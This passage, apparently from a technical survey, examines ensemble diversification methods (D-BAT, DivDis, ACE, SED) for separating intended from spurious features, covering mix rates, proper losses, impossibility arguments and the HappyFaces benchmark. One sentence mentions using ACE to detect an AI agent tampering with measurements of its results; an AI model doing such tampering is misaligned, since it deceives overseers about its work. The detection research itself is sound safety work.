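Lee et al. and Pagliardini et al. each found their own loss better on unlabeled points they had chosen themselves. Benoit, Jiang et al. (2023) tested how the choice of points affects the result in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning data unlike the training data.) They describe an unlabeled set by its "spurious ratio", the share of inputs on which the spurious classifier is right. With two candidate features, the mix rate is one minus this ratio, so a spurious ratio of 0.25 is a mix rate of 0.75.

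### The geometry of the two losses

The first task uses points in a square centered on zero. The intended rule labels a point 1 if it lies to the right of the vertical axis, and the spurious rule labels it 1 if it lies below the horizontal axis. The two rules agree in the lower right and upper left quadrants, which contain all the labeled data, and conflict in the upper right and lower left. Every classifier is a straight line through the center. The first classifier has already learned the spurious rule, and the experiment tests which line the second one will learn.

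To fit the labeled data, the second line must not cut through the upper left or lower right quadrant. It can therefore lie at any angle from 0° (the spurious rule) to 90° (the intended rule), and only the unlabeled data can narrow that range.

At a mix rate of 1, the unlabeled points fill only the two conflicting quadrants. D-BAT trains the second classifier to contradict the first on all of these points, so its line cannot cross those quadrants. The only such line that also fits the labeled data is the vertical axis, which is the intended rule. At a mix rate of 0.5, the unlabeled points fill all four quadrants evenly, so a classifier that contradicts the spurious rule on all of them is that rule reversed, which is wrong on every labeled example.

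According to Proposition 1 in the paper, D-BAT finds the intended rule in the first case and the reversed rule in the second, whatever the weight α on disagreement. The second half of the proof assumes classifiers that assign probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so a single agreement on an unlabeled point makes the loss infinite. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a single mistake on a labeled point also makes it infinite, and the proof is weakened because it gives no way to compare the two. When probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, α matters. If unlabeled inputs look just like labeled ones wherever the features agree, the second model reverses its training labels at this mix rate only when α is above 2. Benoit and colleagues observed the reversal in experiments with a large enough α.

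To compare the losses alone, they also wrote a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one after another, as D-BAT does. They call it DivDis-Seq. Its loss is lowest when the second classifier disagrees with the first on half of the unlabeled points. The intended rule does exactly that at a mix rate of 0.5, and DivDis-Seq finds it. At a mix rate of 1 the intended rule disagrees with the spurious one everywhere, so the line stops at 45°, halfway between the two rules. For a mix rate *m* from 0.5 to 1, the paper's formula for the angle becomes

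$$\beta = 90^\circ - \arctan\left(2 - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

At *m* = 0.75, the line lies at about 56°. If the points are evenly spread, the line mislabels a fraction (2*m* − 1)/(2*m*) of the conflicting examples, which is one third at *m* = 0.75 and one half at *m* = 1.

Linear classifiers trained on 500 labeled and 5,000 unlabeled points behaved as the proposition predicts, and a small neural network showed the same pattern. The paper has experiments but no proof for the original DivDis, which trains its heads together. In those experiments, DivDis recovered both rules at a mix rate of 0.5 but missed the intended rule at 1.

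Proposition 1 does not cover mix rates below 0.5, although a system that encounters only occasional exceptions would have such a rate. At these rates, the DivDis loss conflicts with the source loss, as it did for the 100 photographs with a mix rate of 0.2.

### The same pattern in images

Benoit and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST-CIFAR, the images that join a digit to a car or truck. They kept digit and vehicle perfectly correlated in the labeled data, varied how often the unlabeled images broke the pairing (the mix rate), and measured accuracy on a balanced test set. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1, and both versions of DivDis did best at 0.5. At other mix rates, accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower. Every method fell to chance as the conflicting examples disappeared. Digits joined to pictures of clothing gave the same result. All these scores are for the better of the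 learned hypotheses, because the researchers assumed that the second stage always picks it. A real user could not do better than these scores.

The weights do not seem to explain where each method performs best. Benoit and colleagues used weights of 5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis, while Pagliardini and colleagues never went above 1 for D-BAT. A smaller weight should reduce the harm from an unsuitable loss, but larger weights generally gave better accuracy. When Benoit and colleagues chose the best weight separately for each mix rate, using balanced labeled data that a user would not normally have, each method still peaked at the same mix rate as before. Training more than two hypotheses did not help either.

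The effect was much smaller on celebrity photographs. In this test (CelebA-CC), the label was hair color and the spurious feature was gender, and the researchers measured average accuracy:

| Mix rate of the unlabeled set | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again performs best at the mix rate the theory predicts, but its score changes by less than two points between mix rates of 0.5 and 1. Removing the conflicting examples lowers the score by 10 points for D-BAT and 13 for DivDis-Seq, compared with their best results. On real photographs, then, having plenty of conflicting examples seems to matter more than matching the exact rate. No rates between 0 and 0.5 were tested, so it is harder to say how many conflicting examples are needed.

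### When the correct concepts minimize the loss

Benoit and colleagues suggest choosing a loss, or a mixture of losses, to suit the estimated spurious ratio, or collecting unlabeled data with a suitable ratio. Both approaches require an estimate of how often an unidentified spurious feature fails. Daniels and colleagues designed ACE so that engineers need only a lower bound on this rate, and they give a general explanation of why the older losses need more information.

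They borrow the idea of a *proper* scoring rule. Here, a loss is proper if no set of heads can achieve a lower value than the correct concepts do. If a loss isn't proper, minimizing it more thoroughly can make the classifiers worse.

The DivDis loss is lowest for independent heads, so it is proper only if the correct concepts are themselves independent on the unlabeled data. Write $p_1(0)$ for the share of unlabeled inputs on which the first concept is 0, and so on. Under independence, the first concept is 0 and the second is 1 on a share $p_1(0)\,p_2(1)$ of the inputs. Adding the opposite case gives the one mix rate at which DivDis is proper:

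$$r^* = p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0).$$

D-BAT's loss reaches zero only if the heads give opposite answers on every input, so it is proper only at a mix rate of 1. ACE's loss is proper at any mix rate if its bounds do not exceed the true shares.

The ideal mix rate for DivDis, *r\**, is usually quoted as 0.5, which holds when each label makes up half of the unlabeled set. If instead 90% of the unlabeled photographs show cows and 90% show grass, *r\** falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

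The benchmarks are often unbalanced in this way. In CelebA-CC, dark-haired women outnumber blond men by 49 to 1 among the conflicting examples. As Daniels and colleagues raised the mix rate on this dataset, the shares of the labels changed and *r\** rose. At a mix rate of 0.75, *r\** was 0.75, and at a mix rate of 1, it was 0.96. At a mix rate of 1, the correct pair of heads has only about 0.14 bits of mutual information, compared with 1 bit for balanced data. A similar imbalance may explain why DivDis-Seq lost so little on celebrity photographs when every unlabeled example was conflicting.

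The proof of ACE's guarantee assumes, for simplicity, that ACE selects its examples from the whole unlabeled set, but in the image experiments it selected them from batches of 64. With a bound of 0.1 split evenly between the two patterns, ACE picks three examples of each pattern per batch. If the true mix rate is also 0.1, a random batch contains fewer than three examples of a given pattern about 37% of the time, and ACE must then fill the remaining places with examples on which the heads should agree. A safe bound therefore has to be somewhat below the true rate.

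### ACE with a bound that is too high or too low

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They used six completely correlated datasets: a two-dimensional grid, digits joined to clothing, digits joined to vehicles, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC, and pairs of sentences. In the sentence task, the classifier must recognize when one sentence contradicts another, but in the source data all the contradictions contain negation words and none of the other pairs do. The researchers ran ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, measured accuracy on both the intended and the spurious concept, and compared the results with ordinary training.

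ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1. ACE with a bound of 0.5 did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above, but did poorly below 0.5. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as Benoit and colleagues also found. D-BAT's median result was low at every mix rate, which Daniels and colleagues attribute to datasets where neither feature is much simpler than the other.

With the lower bound, ACE lost accuracy as the mix rate rose, even though its assumption still held. At a mix rate of 1, a bound of 0.1 makes ACE reward disagreement on only a tenth of the inputs, so many incorrect pairs of heads reach the same minimum loss as the correct pair. The bound therefore needs to be close to the true rate as well as below it.

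Setting the bound too high hurt accuracy less than these averages suggest. On Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and the sentence pairs, ACE with a bound of 0.5 had roughly the best worst-group accuracy on the intended concept across all mix rates. Raising the bound gradually during training also made ACE much more accurate at low mix rates. Perhaps the clearest disagreements, which ACE selects first, steer the heads toward the right features before the bound becomes too high.

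The balance between the two kinds of conflicting examples also mattered. At a mix rate of 0.1, blond men make up only 0.2% of the unlabeled set in CelebA-CC. The ACE variant that pools both patterns did better on CelebA-CC and the other two unbalanced datasets, while the variant with separate bounds did better on the balanced ones. To choose between the variants, a user has to know something about which conflicting examples occur, as well as how many.

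### When the source data include a few exceptions

Besides the extreme case of complete correlation, Daniels and colleagues tested the standard Waterbirds dataset, in which some labeled source images show birds on the wrong background. These images help a bird classifier, but their labels are wrong for a background classifier. Because both heads must fit these labels, training makes it harder for one head to learn to classify only the background.

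| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% ± 2.3 |

ACE with the higher bound was much better than DivDis at recovering the background. The difference between them on the worst group of birds was small relative to the variation between runs, so someone who wants only a bird classifier would have little reason to prefer either. On that group, ACE with the lower bound was hardly better than ordinary training.

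Training one head on background labels had raised D-BAT's average bird accuracy to 89.6%, but its worst-group accuracy reached only 50.3%, no better than with ordinary training. With the same labels, ACE with a bound of 0.5 reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.6%. However, someone who can supply background labels for the source images has already identified the spurious feature.

### Estimating the mix rate without labels

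If the bound should be just below the true mix rate, engineers need to estimate that rate. Daniels and colleagues propose running ACE with many bounds and comparing the loss on held-out data. ACE averages its loss over the inputs it selects, so the loss should stay about the same as the bound rises, until the bound passes the true rate and ACE has to select inputs on which the concepts agree.

Of the 100 cow and camel photographs, 20 are conflicting. With the correct pair of heads at 99% confidence, the loss is about 0.04 for any bound up to 0.2, but it rises to about 0.9 at a bound of 0.22 and about 3.1 at 0.3. An engineer who saw these values would choose 0.2, the actual share of conflicting photographs.

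This calculation keeps the heads fixed, but in practice new heads are trained for each bound. With a bound of 0.3, flexible heads could learn to disagree on some photographs of cows on grass, which would lower the loss and hide the jump. In tests on image datasets, the held-out loss was a very strong signal of the mix rate on two synthetic datasets (digits with clothing and digits with vehicles), but only a moderate one on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC.

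The procedure also needs a rule for how large an increase in loss to accept. Daniels and colleagues chose the highest bound whose loss was within the 20th percentile, and found that this worked reasonably well. They acknowledge that they set this threshold ad hoc, using knowledge of the true mix rate and test performance that a user would not have. They leave to future work whether the same threshold suits other datasets and models. The search requires many training runs, and its result applies only to the unlabeled set used, so it would be out of date if the mix rate later changed.

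### Diverse hypotheses can all be wrong

A suitable mix rate does not guarantee a correct hypothesis, because a flexible enough network can fit the source data and still label the unlabeled inputs in any way. With two labels, 100 photographs can be labeled in 2¹⁰⁰ ways. Benoit and colleagues asked how far diversity alone can narrow these down.

According to Proposition 2 in their paper, a set of *N* unlabeled inputs can have 2*N* − 1 hypotheses such that any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none labels more than half correctly. A user could therefore have 127 diverse classifiers for 64 photographs, none of which labels them more accurately than random guessing would.

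The proof uses a *Hadamard code*, a list of 2*N* strings of zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions. For four photographs, one such list is

0000, 0011, 0101, 0110, 1111, 1100, 1010, 1001.

Each string represents a classifier's answers on the four photographs. If the correct answers are 0000, the other seven strings each get at least two wrong. If the correct answers are 0001, flipping the last digit of every string turns 0000 into the correct answer. Any two strings still differ in as many positions as before, so the other seven still get at least two wrong.

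The proposition is too general, because Hadamard codes do not exist for every *N*. With three photographs, for example, no list of the required kind is long enough. The construction works whenever *N* is a power of two, which is enough to make the point. But it shows only that such hypotheses exist, and training might never produce them.

Benoit and colleagues examined the hypotheses that training with D-BAT and DivDis produces. For each hypothesis, they trained two new networks on the labels it assigned and measured how often the two agreed on fresh images. A high *agreement score* means that the labeling is natural for networks of this type to learn. On a task that divided ten kinds of object into two groups of five, the intended labeling scored 0.83 and random labels scored 0.63. The D-BAT and DivDis hypotheses scored 0.82 and 0.81, but their accuracy on the intended task was only 60.1%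 and 57.3%. The methods had found labelings that were about as learnable as the intended one but different from it. This was a hard test, because the division into groups was rather arbitrary.

On Waterbirds, which involves a more natural concept, the outcome depended on pretraining. Without it, the hypotheses had agreement scores of about 0.9, but worst-group accuracy was 25.3% for D-BAT and 28.9% for DivDis. With pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the agreement scores hardly changed (0.86 for both), but worst-group accuracy rose to 59.1% and 81.3%. If networks tend to form the same natural categories as people, as Daniels and colleagues hope, these results suggest that they are more likely to do so after learning from many ordinary photographs.

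### The choice of pretrained model

Benoit and colleagues then compared ten combinations of network architecture and pretraining. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy on Office-Home for five of them. In Office-Home, a classifier learns 65 kinds of household and office objects from product pictures and clip art, then has to recognize them in real photographs. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and ViT-B/16 is a transformer. MoCo-v2 and MAE are ways of pretraining on ImageNet images without their labels.

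| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC: ordinary / D-BAT / DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary / D-BAT / DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6 / 15.0 / 25.0 | 10.4 / 9.5 / 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1 / 67.7 / 70.5 | 58.3 / 58.2 / 55.9 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 / 36.1 / 49.4 | 25.2 / 27.1 / 28.3 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 33.1 / 57.2 / 22.7 | 75.9 / 79.2 / 70.7 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9 / 55.5 / 38.9 | 61.2 / 61.9 / 47.9 |

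For each method and dataset, the second-best model scored 10 to 21 points below the best. The transformer pretrained on ImageNet labels was the best model on Office-Home, but with DivDis on Waterbirds-CC it did worse than ordinary training. On Office-Home, switching to this transformer raised accuracy far more than adding diversification to any model did.

Implementation details can change the results even when the architecture and pretraining are the same. Lee and colleagues reported 82.4% for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, 12 points above the 70.5% in the table. Benoit and colleagues turned off the random image alterations that DivDis normally trains with and used a ready-made copy of the dataset instead of rebuilding it.

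More hypotheses did not make up for a weaker model. With the second-best model on Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's best hypothesis stayed at 57.1% as the number of hypotheses rose from two to five, and DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. With as many as 64 heads, DivDis became less accurate. The researchers suspect that averaging the loss over so many pairs of heads makes it hard to optimize.

A user also could not pick the model by its general quality. The MAE transformer had the highest accuracy on ImageNet but was well behind the best model in every test. Benoit and colleagues found that the best architecture can change with the unlabeled data, and they warn that a model chosen on one dataset may do badly on another. To find the right model, a user would have to compare candidates on labeled conflicting examples, and a search over ten models could easily use more of those labels than the handful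 needed to choose between two heads.

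## What cannot be learned when the features never separate

The choice of loss, bound and pretrained model matters only if the unlabeled set contains some conflicting examples. If the 100 unlabeled photographs are 50 camels on sand and 50 cows on grass, none of them conflict, and a short proof shows that no algorithm can guarantee a classifier that uses the intended feature.

### The two-world argument

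Let *c(x)* be the label that the animal in photograph *x* implies, and *s(x)* the label that the background implies. In one possible world, the designers mean the animal, so the correct label is always *c(x)*. In another, they mean the background, so it is always *s(x)*. The engineers collect the same labeled and unlabeled photographs in both worlds, and *c* and *s* agree on every one. The source labels are therefore the same in both worlds, and so are any labels that the engineers ask a person to add to the unlabeled photographs.

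A learning algorithm turns all this material into a classifier *f*. The material is identical, so *f* is identical too. (If the algorithm uses random numbers, the same draw produces the same *f* in both worlds.) Now give *f* a cow on sand, or any other conflicting example. There are only two labels, and *c(x)* and *s(x)* differ, so *f(x)* matches one of them and misses the other:

$$\mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq c(x)] + \mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq s(x)] = 1.$$

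Averaging over the conflicting examples in deployment gives

$$E_c + E_s = 1,$$

where $E_c$ and $E_s$ are the error rates on those examples in the two worlds. Their average is one half, and in at least one world the classifier does no better than a coin. If a share *r* of all deployment inputs is conflicting, these examples add *r*/2 to the overall error rate, averaged over the two worlds.

The argument applies to any algorithm and any amount of data in which the features never separate. A learner can still be right in one world. If it always picks the background, it makes no errors on conflicting examples when the designers mean the background, but gets all of them wrong when they mean the animal. With three or more labels, *f* can miss both answers, so its error rates in the two worlds sum to at least one. A classifier that may decline to answer can make fewer errors in both worlds if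 it can recognize which inputs to decline.

Any way around the argument has to add information. A description such as "label the animal and ignore the ground" does this because it would be different in the other world. Inspecting the model can also help, since a heat map would highlight the same patch of sand in both worlds but the designers would object to it in only one. A *prior*, a preference among hypotheses that the learner has before it sees the data, is the same in both worlds. It therefore lowers the error in one world by raising it in the other, and helps only if it favors the world that is more likely to be real.

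Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, make it possible to calculate how much a prior helps. They treat the task itself as a random draw from a known distribution and prove that the best learner gives each input its most probable label, given everything it has seen. Suppose the animal concept has a prior probability of π. The photographs and labels are equally likely under either concept, so the probability is still π after the learner has seen them all. The lowest possible expected error in deployment is then

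$$r \cdot \min(\pi,\, 1-\pi).$$

At π = 0.5 this is *r*/2, as in the two-world argument, and at π = 0.9 it falls to 0.1*r*. Dong and colleagues also measure difficulty by the average entropy that remains in the target labels after learning, which here is *r* bits at π = 0.5 and about 0.47*r* bits at π = 0.9. More photographs of the same kind would not reduce either measure.

In one of their examples, the correct boundary always passes through the middle of the target inputs, so a learner that knows this can find the boundary from the inputs' positions, without any target labels. This breaks a premise of the two-world argument, because a different concept would have come with different unlabeled inputs. Something similar might hold for photographs. If designers interested in terrain would also have collected empty landscapes, a collection with an animal in every picture is some evidence that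 they meant the animal. But the learner has to know how the designers' aims affect what they collect, and that knowledge is again a prior.

### Impossibility results in domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the study of how to learn from one distribution (the source) to classify inputs from another (the target). In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied which assumptions guarantee success when a learner has labeled source examples and unlabeled target inputs. One common assumption is *covariate shift*, which means that each input has the same label in both distributions. Two others are that the two input distributions are close, and that some classifier available to the learner has low error on both. Earlier work had shown that these last two assumptions are enough together. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot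 replace either one.

The proof also compares two possible labeling rules. In its simplest version, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the source, all labeled 0, and the even-numbered points are the target. One rule labels every target point 1, and the other labels them all 0. Both rules fit the source perfectly, and finer spacing brings the source and target distributions arbitrarily close together. The learner's error rates on the target under the two rules sum to one, so under at least one rule it has at least a 50% chance of mislabeling at least half of the target.

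This learner has many conflicting examples, because the rules disagree on every target input, but it has no labels for them. A label for one even-numbered point would decide between the two rules. In the cow and camel worlds, the learner has seen no conflicting examples, so even labels for all 100 unlabeled photographs would not decide between the rules. The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues therefore does not count against DivDis, which uses 4 or 16 target labels, but the two-world argument does when the unlabeled set has a mix rate of zero.

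The cow and camel task also violates Ben-David and colleagues' assumption that the source and target distributions are close. To measure the distance between the distributions, they consider every set of inputs on which two of the available classifiers disagree, find the set whose probability differs most between source and target, and double that difference. The photographs on which the animal and background classifiers disagree have probability 0 in the source and *r*, the mix rate, in deployment, so the distance is at least 2*r*. Engineers can estimate this distance from unlabeled inputs, but if those inputs include no such photographs, the two distributions may look closer than they are.

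Unlabeled target data can still help. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) includes a theorem about tasks on which no learner finds an error-free classifier without using such data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that the data help and describe settings in which most of the sample can be unlabeled. But they also show that the total sample required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under strong assumptions about how source and target are related.

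### Invented disagreement

The two-world argument concerns the final classifier, so it does not rule out a diversification algorithm that happens to learn one head for the animal and one for the background. But without conflicting examples, these heads give the same answer on every photograph that enters the loss. The loss therefore penalizes them as if they were identical, and training pushes them to disagree. Only ACE with a bound of zero would avoid this, because it would then select no photographs.

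Suppose one camera took all the source photographs and another took all the unlabeled ones. The second camera's lens leaves a faint dark mark in one corner. Both sets show the same kinds of animals and backgrounds in the same combinations. A head can give the right label when there is no mark and a different label when there is, without changing its source loss.

The table compares three partners for the background head, using the same measures as before, with fully confident heads and a bound of 0.2 for ACE. The last partner labels bright photographs from the second camera "camel" and dark ones "cow". Half of the photographs of each animal are bright.

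| Second head | DivDis: mutual information | D-BAT: penalized, of 100 | ACE: penalized, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the animal everywhere | 1 bit | 100 | 20 |
| Follows the animal, but reverses its answer if it sees the mark | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the animal, but goes by brightness if it sees the mark | 0 bits | 50 | 0 |

The animal head is the worst or tied for worst in the table on each of the three losses, even though it is the only head that labels the unlabeled photographs correctly.

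Asking a person for labels then gives false reassurance. The background head and the brightness head disagree on 50 photographs, and active querying sends some of these to a person. The person labels a camel on sand a camel, so the background head is right every time and is chosen. The engineers have only seen their classifier beat one that depended on a mark on the lens, so they still don't know how it would label cows on sand.

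The lens mark is the kind of shortcut that Pagliardini and colleagues warned about for D-BAT, and Daniels and colleagues for ACE. Simplicity bias still affects the second model, and a mark in the corner is much simpler than a camel's shape.

Conflicting examples in the unlabeled set do not fully prevent this. On the standard Waterbirds data, Daniels and colleagues first chose among D-BAT models by their combined loss on held-out source and unlabeled data. The chosen models performed extremely poorly, and they think this is probably because D-BAT can overfit to the disagreement term. They raise a similar concern about one of their own applications, detecting when an AI agent has tampered with the measurements of its results. All the unlabeled cases there are harder than the labeled ones, so difficulty, like the lens mark, could let heads disagree on cases where the true concepts agree.

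### When the missing examples do harm

An unlabeled set without conflicting examples does no harm if deployment has none either. If every cow the system encounters is standing on grass, the animal and background classifiers always give the same output, so it doesn't matter which one the engineers have. Lee and colleagues describe their setting as close to *transductive learning*, where the unlabeled inputs are the ones the learner has to label. In a strictly transductive task, a lack of conflicting examples is always harmless in this sense. But diversification can still cause errors. The brightness head is wrong on half of the second camera's photographs, and an ensemble that averages the heads would make less confident predictions on unambiguous inputs.

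The dangerous case is when the features separate in deployment but not in the unlabeled set. The engineers might collect photographs from farms they know, then sell the system to someone who keeps cows in a desert. A classifier that relies on the background would be perfectly accurate on held-out data and match a person's labels for the unlabeled photographs, but it would get every cow on sand wrong. Another 10,000 photographs from the same farms would not fix this, though they would make the engineers more confident. The engineers can't tell from the collected data whether they are in this case or the harmless one, where the features don't separate in deployment either, because the two cases differ only in photographs they haven't collected.

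Features can also separate in the distribution the engineers sample from, but too rarely to appear in the sample. The chance that a sample contains no conflicting examples follows the same formula as for random labels. When one photograph in 10,000 is conflicting, a set of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing none, and a set of about 30,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. More data from the same source helps here, unlike with the desert farm, but a single conflicting photograph may do little for the methods described so far. The lowest mix rate at which Daniels and colleagues compared them was 0.1, a thousand times the rate in this example. The average error is small at such low rates, but a system that classifies a million photographs would still receive about 100 conflicting ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious each mistake would be.

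### The clustering objection

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduced HappyFaces, an image benchmark from Aligned AI. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. Word and expression always match in the labeled set, while the unlabeled set contains all four combinations. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the word and another for the expression. One of the benchmark's two scores is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy. The best result at the time was 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%. A reader objected that if the methods need all the combinations in the unlabeled set, they may only be sorting that set into groups.

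To the reader, this seemed less like a problem of unfamiliar inputs than like clustering, in which an algorithm groups unlabeled data by similarity. The reader proposed a simple recipe:

1. Sort the unlabeled images into four clusters.
2. Use the labeled images to identify the cluster of smiling "HAPPY" faces and the cluster of unsmiling "SAD" faces.
3. Build two classifiers. Each counts one of the two remaining clusters as happy and the other as sad, and they make opposite choices.

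The reader expected this method not to win the contest, because its first step does not use the label information about two of the clusters. *Semi-supervised clustering*, which uses that information, should do better.

Much of this seems right. ACE favors boundaries in regions with few inputs, and many clustering methods use the same gaps. The recipe also depends on the unlabeled set just as DivDis does, since without smiling "SAD" faces there is no such cluster. But clusters alone do not determine the concepts. There are four ways to label the two remaining clusters, and the recipe keeps only two. A classifier for "smiling or marked HAPPY", which the recipe excludes, fits the labeled images equally well. An algorithm could also group the faces by lighting or age, and the labels would then have to guide it to the relevant features.

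Aligned AI gave its best reply later in the same discussion, in answer to a different point. Someone had asked how to stop contestants from cropping the images so that one classifier saw only the word and the other only the face. Cropping would produce both classifiers from the labeled images alone, even at a mix rate of zero. The answer was that this would be cheating, because contestants would be using their own knowledge of the features. An objection followed that a customer buying a safety system would want it to include such knowledge. Aligned AI agreed that companies should employ engineers who know the domain. It said that HappyFaces looks like a training set but was intended as a toy model of monitoring, in which an algorithm helps those engineers notice and correct features that separate unexpectedly in deployment.

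This partly answers the clustering objection. A monitoring system cannot wait for four well-filled clusters, and Aligned AI ultimately aimed for a method that could work from a single image. One image does not form a cluster, so such a method would have to find the second hypothesis in the labeled data and use the new image only to recognize that this hypothesis matters. A result at a mix rate of 10% is still far from working with one image. In monitoring, the unlabeled data also arrive after deployment, so the first conflicting example is an input the system already has to handle.

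## What can stand in for the missing data

Engineers whose unlabeled set contains no conflicting examples can wait for deployment to supply some or look for a substitute. Diversification needs a way to separate the intended and spurious features, and disambiguation needs information about which the designers meant. By the two-world argument, further processing of the same photographs cannot provide that information, so a method that reliably produces the right classifier must get it from somewhere else.

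### Unlabeled data from another domain

One substitute is an existing collection of unlabeled images, even if they differ from those the system will receive. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this on five tasks by running D-BAT once with unlabeled images from the test distribution and once with other images. The table shows accuracy for ordinary training and for the better of D-BAT's two models.

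| Task | Unlabeled test images: ordinary / D-BAT | Other unlabeled images: ordinary / D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 12.3 / 90.2 | 27.1 / 90.1 |
| Digits joined to clothing | 52.9 / 94.8 | 52.9 / 89.0 |
| Digits joined to vehicles | 50.0 / 73.3 | 50.0 / 58.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tumor detection) | 80.3 / 93.1 | 80.3 / 88.8 |
| Office-Home | 50.4 / 51.1 | 51.7 / 51.7 |

The two scores for colored digits come from different tasks, so the seemingly perfect result with other images can't be compared directly with the original one. In the original task, each of the ten digits has its own color in the training data, while the test colors are random. To obtain other images, the researchers removed the digits 5 to 9 from the training and test data and used them, in random colors, as the unlabeled set. That left only five digits to tell apart, so guessing would be right 20% of the time instead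 of 10%.

The researchers built the other two synthetic sets similarly. In one, they joined zeros and ones to clothing other than the coats and dresses in the task, and in the other, to frogs, cats and other things that are neither cars nor trucks. The features were therefore already separated in all three sets, since color no longer depended on shape and a zero no longer appeared with only one kind of image. The results show that unlabeled images can be useful without containing the objects the classifier has to recognize. They provide little evidence about collections that nobody has arranged, because whoever built these sets knew which two features to separate.

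The drop from 73.3% to 58.0% on vehicles may come from a weakness in the substitute images. Suppose the first model relies on the digit. A second model that uses only the other half of the image cannot contradict the first on every frog, because frogs appear with both zeros and ones. But a model that reads the digit and reverses its answer whenever it detects neither a car nor a truck can contradict the first on every frog and still fit the source labels, without learning to tell cars from trucks. When the unlabeled images come from the test distribution, about half of them look just like source images, so reversing the answer on those would raise the source loss. Frog images do not look like source images, so the model can reverse its answer on them without raising that loss. Clothing lost much less accuracy, perhaps because coats and dresses are easier to tell apart than small photographs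 of vehicles.

Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, is a better test of data that nobody designed for the purpose. The unlabeled images came from a different hospital than the test images. D-BAT gained 8.5 percentage points with them, compared with 12.8 with unlabeled test images. Lee and colleagues used the benchmark's unlabeled validation images for DivDis and reached 90.4%, while the best of five other methods that use unlabeled data reached 86.7%. But ordinary training already scores 80.3% on this task, so the labels must provide much of the information needed to identify the intended feature. On Office-Home, D-BAT used artistic images of the same kinds of objects as a substitute and did no better than ordinary training.

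### Hard examples in the source data

Another approach does without a separate unlabeled set. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) point out that it is unclear what unlabeled set would suit a dataset as large as ImageNet. When they used D-BAT's loss at that scale, switching between two unlabeled sets made almost no difference. The models hardly disagreed anyway. Five of them gave an average of 1.1 different answers per ordinary test image.

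Their method, SED, makes the models disagree on the training images that they find hardest. It measures the loss ℓₙ of the combined models on each labeled image and gives the image the weight

$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss in the current batch. SED then adds D-BAT's agreement term for each image, multiplied by this weight. Suppose a batch has four images with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7. The average is 0.5, so the three easy images get a weight of 0.4 and the hard one gets 6.8. Early in training, when all four losses might be 1, every weight would be 1. The disagreement therefore grows stronger as the models become more accurate, and it concentrates on their remaining mistakes.

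On standard Waterbirds, these mistakes are informative. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 show a bird on the wrong background. A network that relies on the background gets those birds wrong, so they receive large weights. The best single SED model reached a worst-group accuracy of about 83%, compared with 76.5% for ordinary training. DivDis reached 87.2% and D-BAT's loss reached 78.3%, both using the benchmark's validation images as the data on which models disagree. When the source data contains a few exceptions, SED therefore gets about two thirds of the improvement that DivDis gets from a separate set of images.

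Under complete correlation there would be no such exceptions. A background classifier would have a low loss on every clear photograph of a cow on grass, and the hard examples would be hard for other reasons, such as blur or poor light. Training two models to disagree about a blurred cow on grass does not separate the animal from the background. It also conflicts with the source loss, which trains both models to predict that image's known label.

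On ImageNet, SED's main benefit came from averaging many models. On ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen to make a standard network fail, an average of 50 SED models scored 50.6%, compared with 42.5% for 50 ordinary models with varied training settings. The best single SED model scored 39.0%, and the best single ordinary model scored 38.5%. SED would therefore be of little help to an engineer who wants to pick one head that has learned the right concept.

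A high diversity score doesn't guarantee useful hypotheses either. In one version of SED, all five models gave different answers to nearly every ordinary test image, and the ensemble classified only 1.0% of those images correctly, though it was good at detecting unfamiliar images, which was its purpose in that experiment. A milder version produced more interesting disagreements. On a drawing labeled "cowboy hat", for example, some of the models answered "comic book", which is also a reasonable description.

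### Generated inputs

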